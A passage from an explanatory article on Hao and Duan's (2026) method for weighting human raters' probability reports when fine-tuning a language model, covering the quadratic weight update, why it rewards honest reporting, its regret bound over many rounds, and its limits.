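If someone can later check the right answer, a developer can reward accuracy with influence instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider questions such as whether a certain road was congested at a certain time. Each rater states a probability, and the developer trains on the weighted average. Once the outcome $o$ (1 or 0) is known, rater $i$'s weight changes from $w_i$ to

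$$w_i\big(1-\alpha\,(r_i-o)^2\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the reported probability and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If there are several questions in one round, the formula uses the average squared error.

Because this formula squares the error, an honest report gives the lowest expected error. A rater who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.24 after reporting 0.6, and 0.40 after reporting 1. Hao and Duan show that a cruder rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 for being within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for being within 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The same rater would then expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more.

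The method also learns whom to trust. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that its total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate rater by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With ten raters, the average excess is at most 0.10 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. The median can do much worse over time, because it may keep ignoring a rater who is always right. But the guarantee only becomes useful after 166 rounds, when the bound falls below 0.25, the squared error from always answering 50 percent. With weekly updates, which Hao and Duan give as an example, that would take more than three years.

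The proof assumes that raters want the largest expected weight, or a payment that depends on it, and don't care which response the model learns to give. A rater who does care may accept a lower weight in later rounds to influence the current result. Raters might also care about their weight relative to other people's, which the proof doesn't cover.

The method can't settle the three raters' disagreement, because no later event will show whether A is better than B. A developer might use the majority's view in place of the right answer, as some methods for estimating raters' reliability in effect do. Hao and Duan prove that this approach isn't truthful either, since raters can gain weight by reporting what they expect the majority to say.
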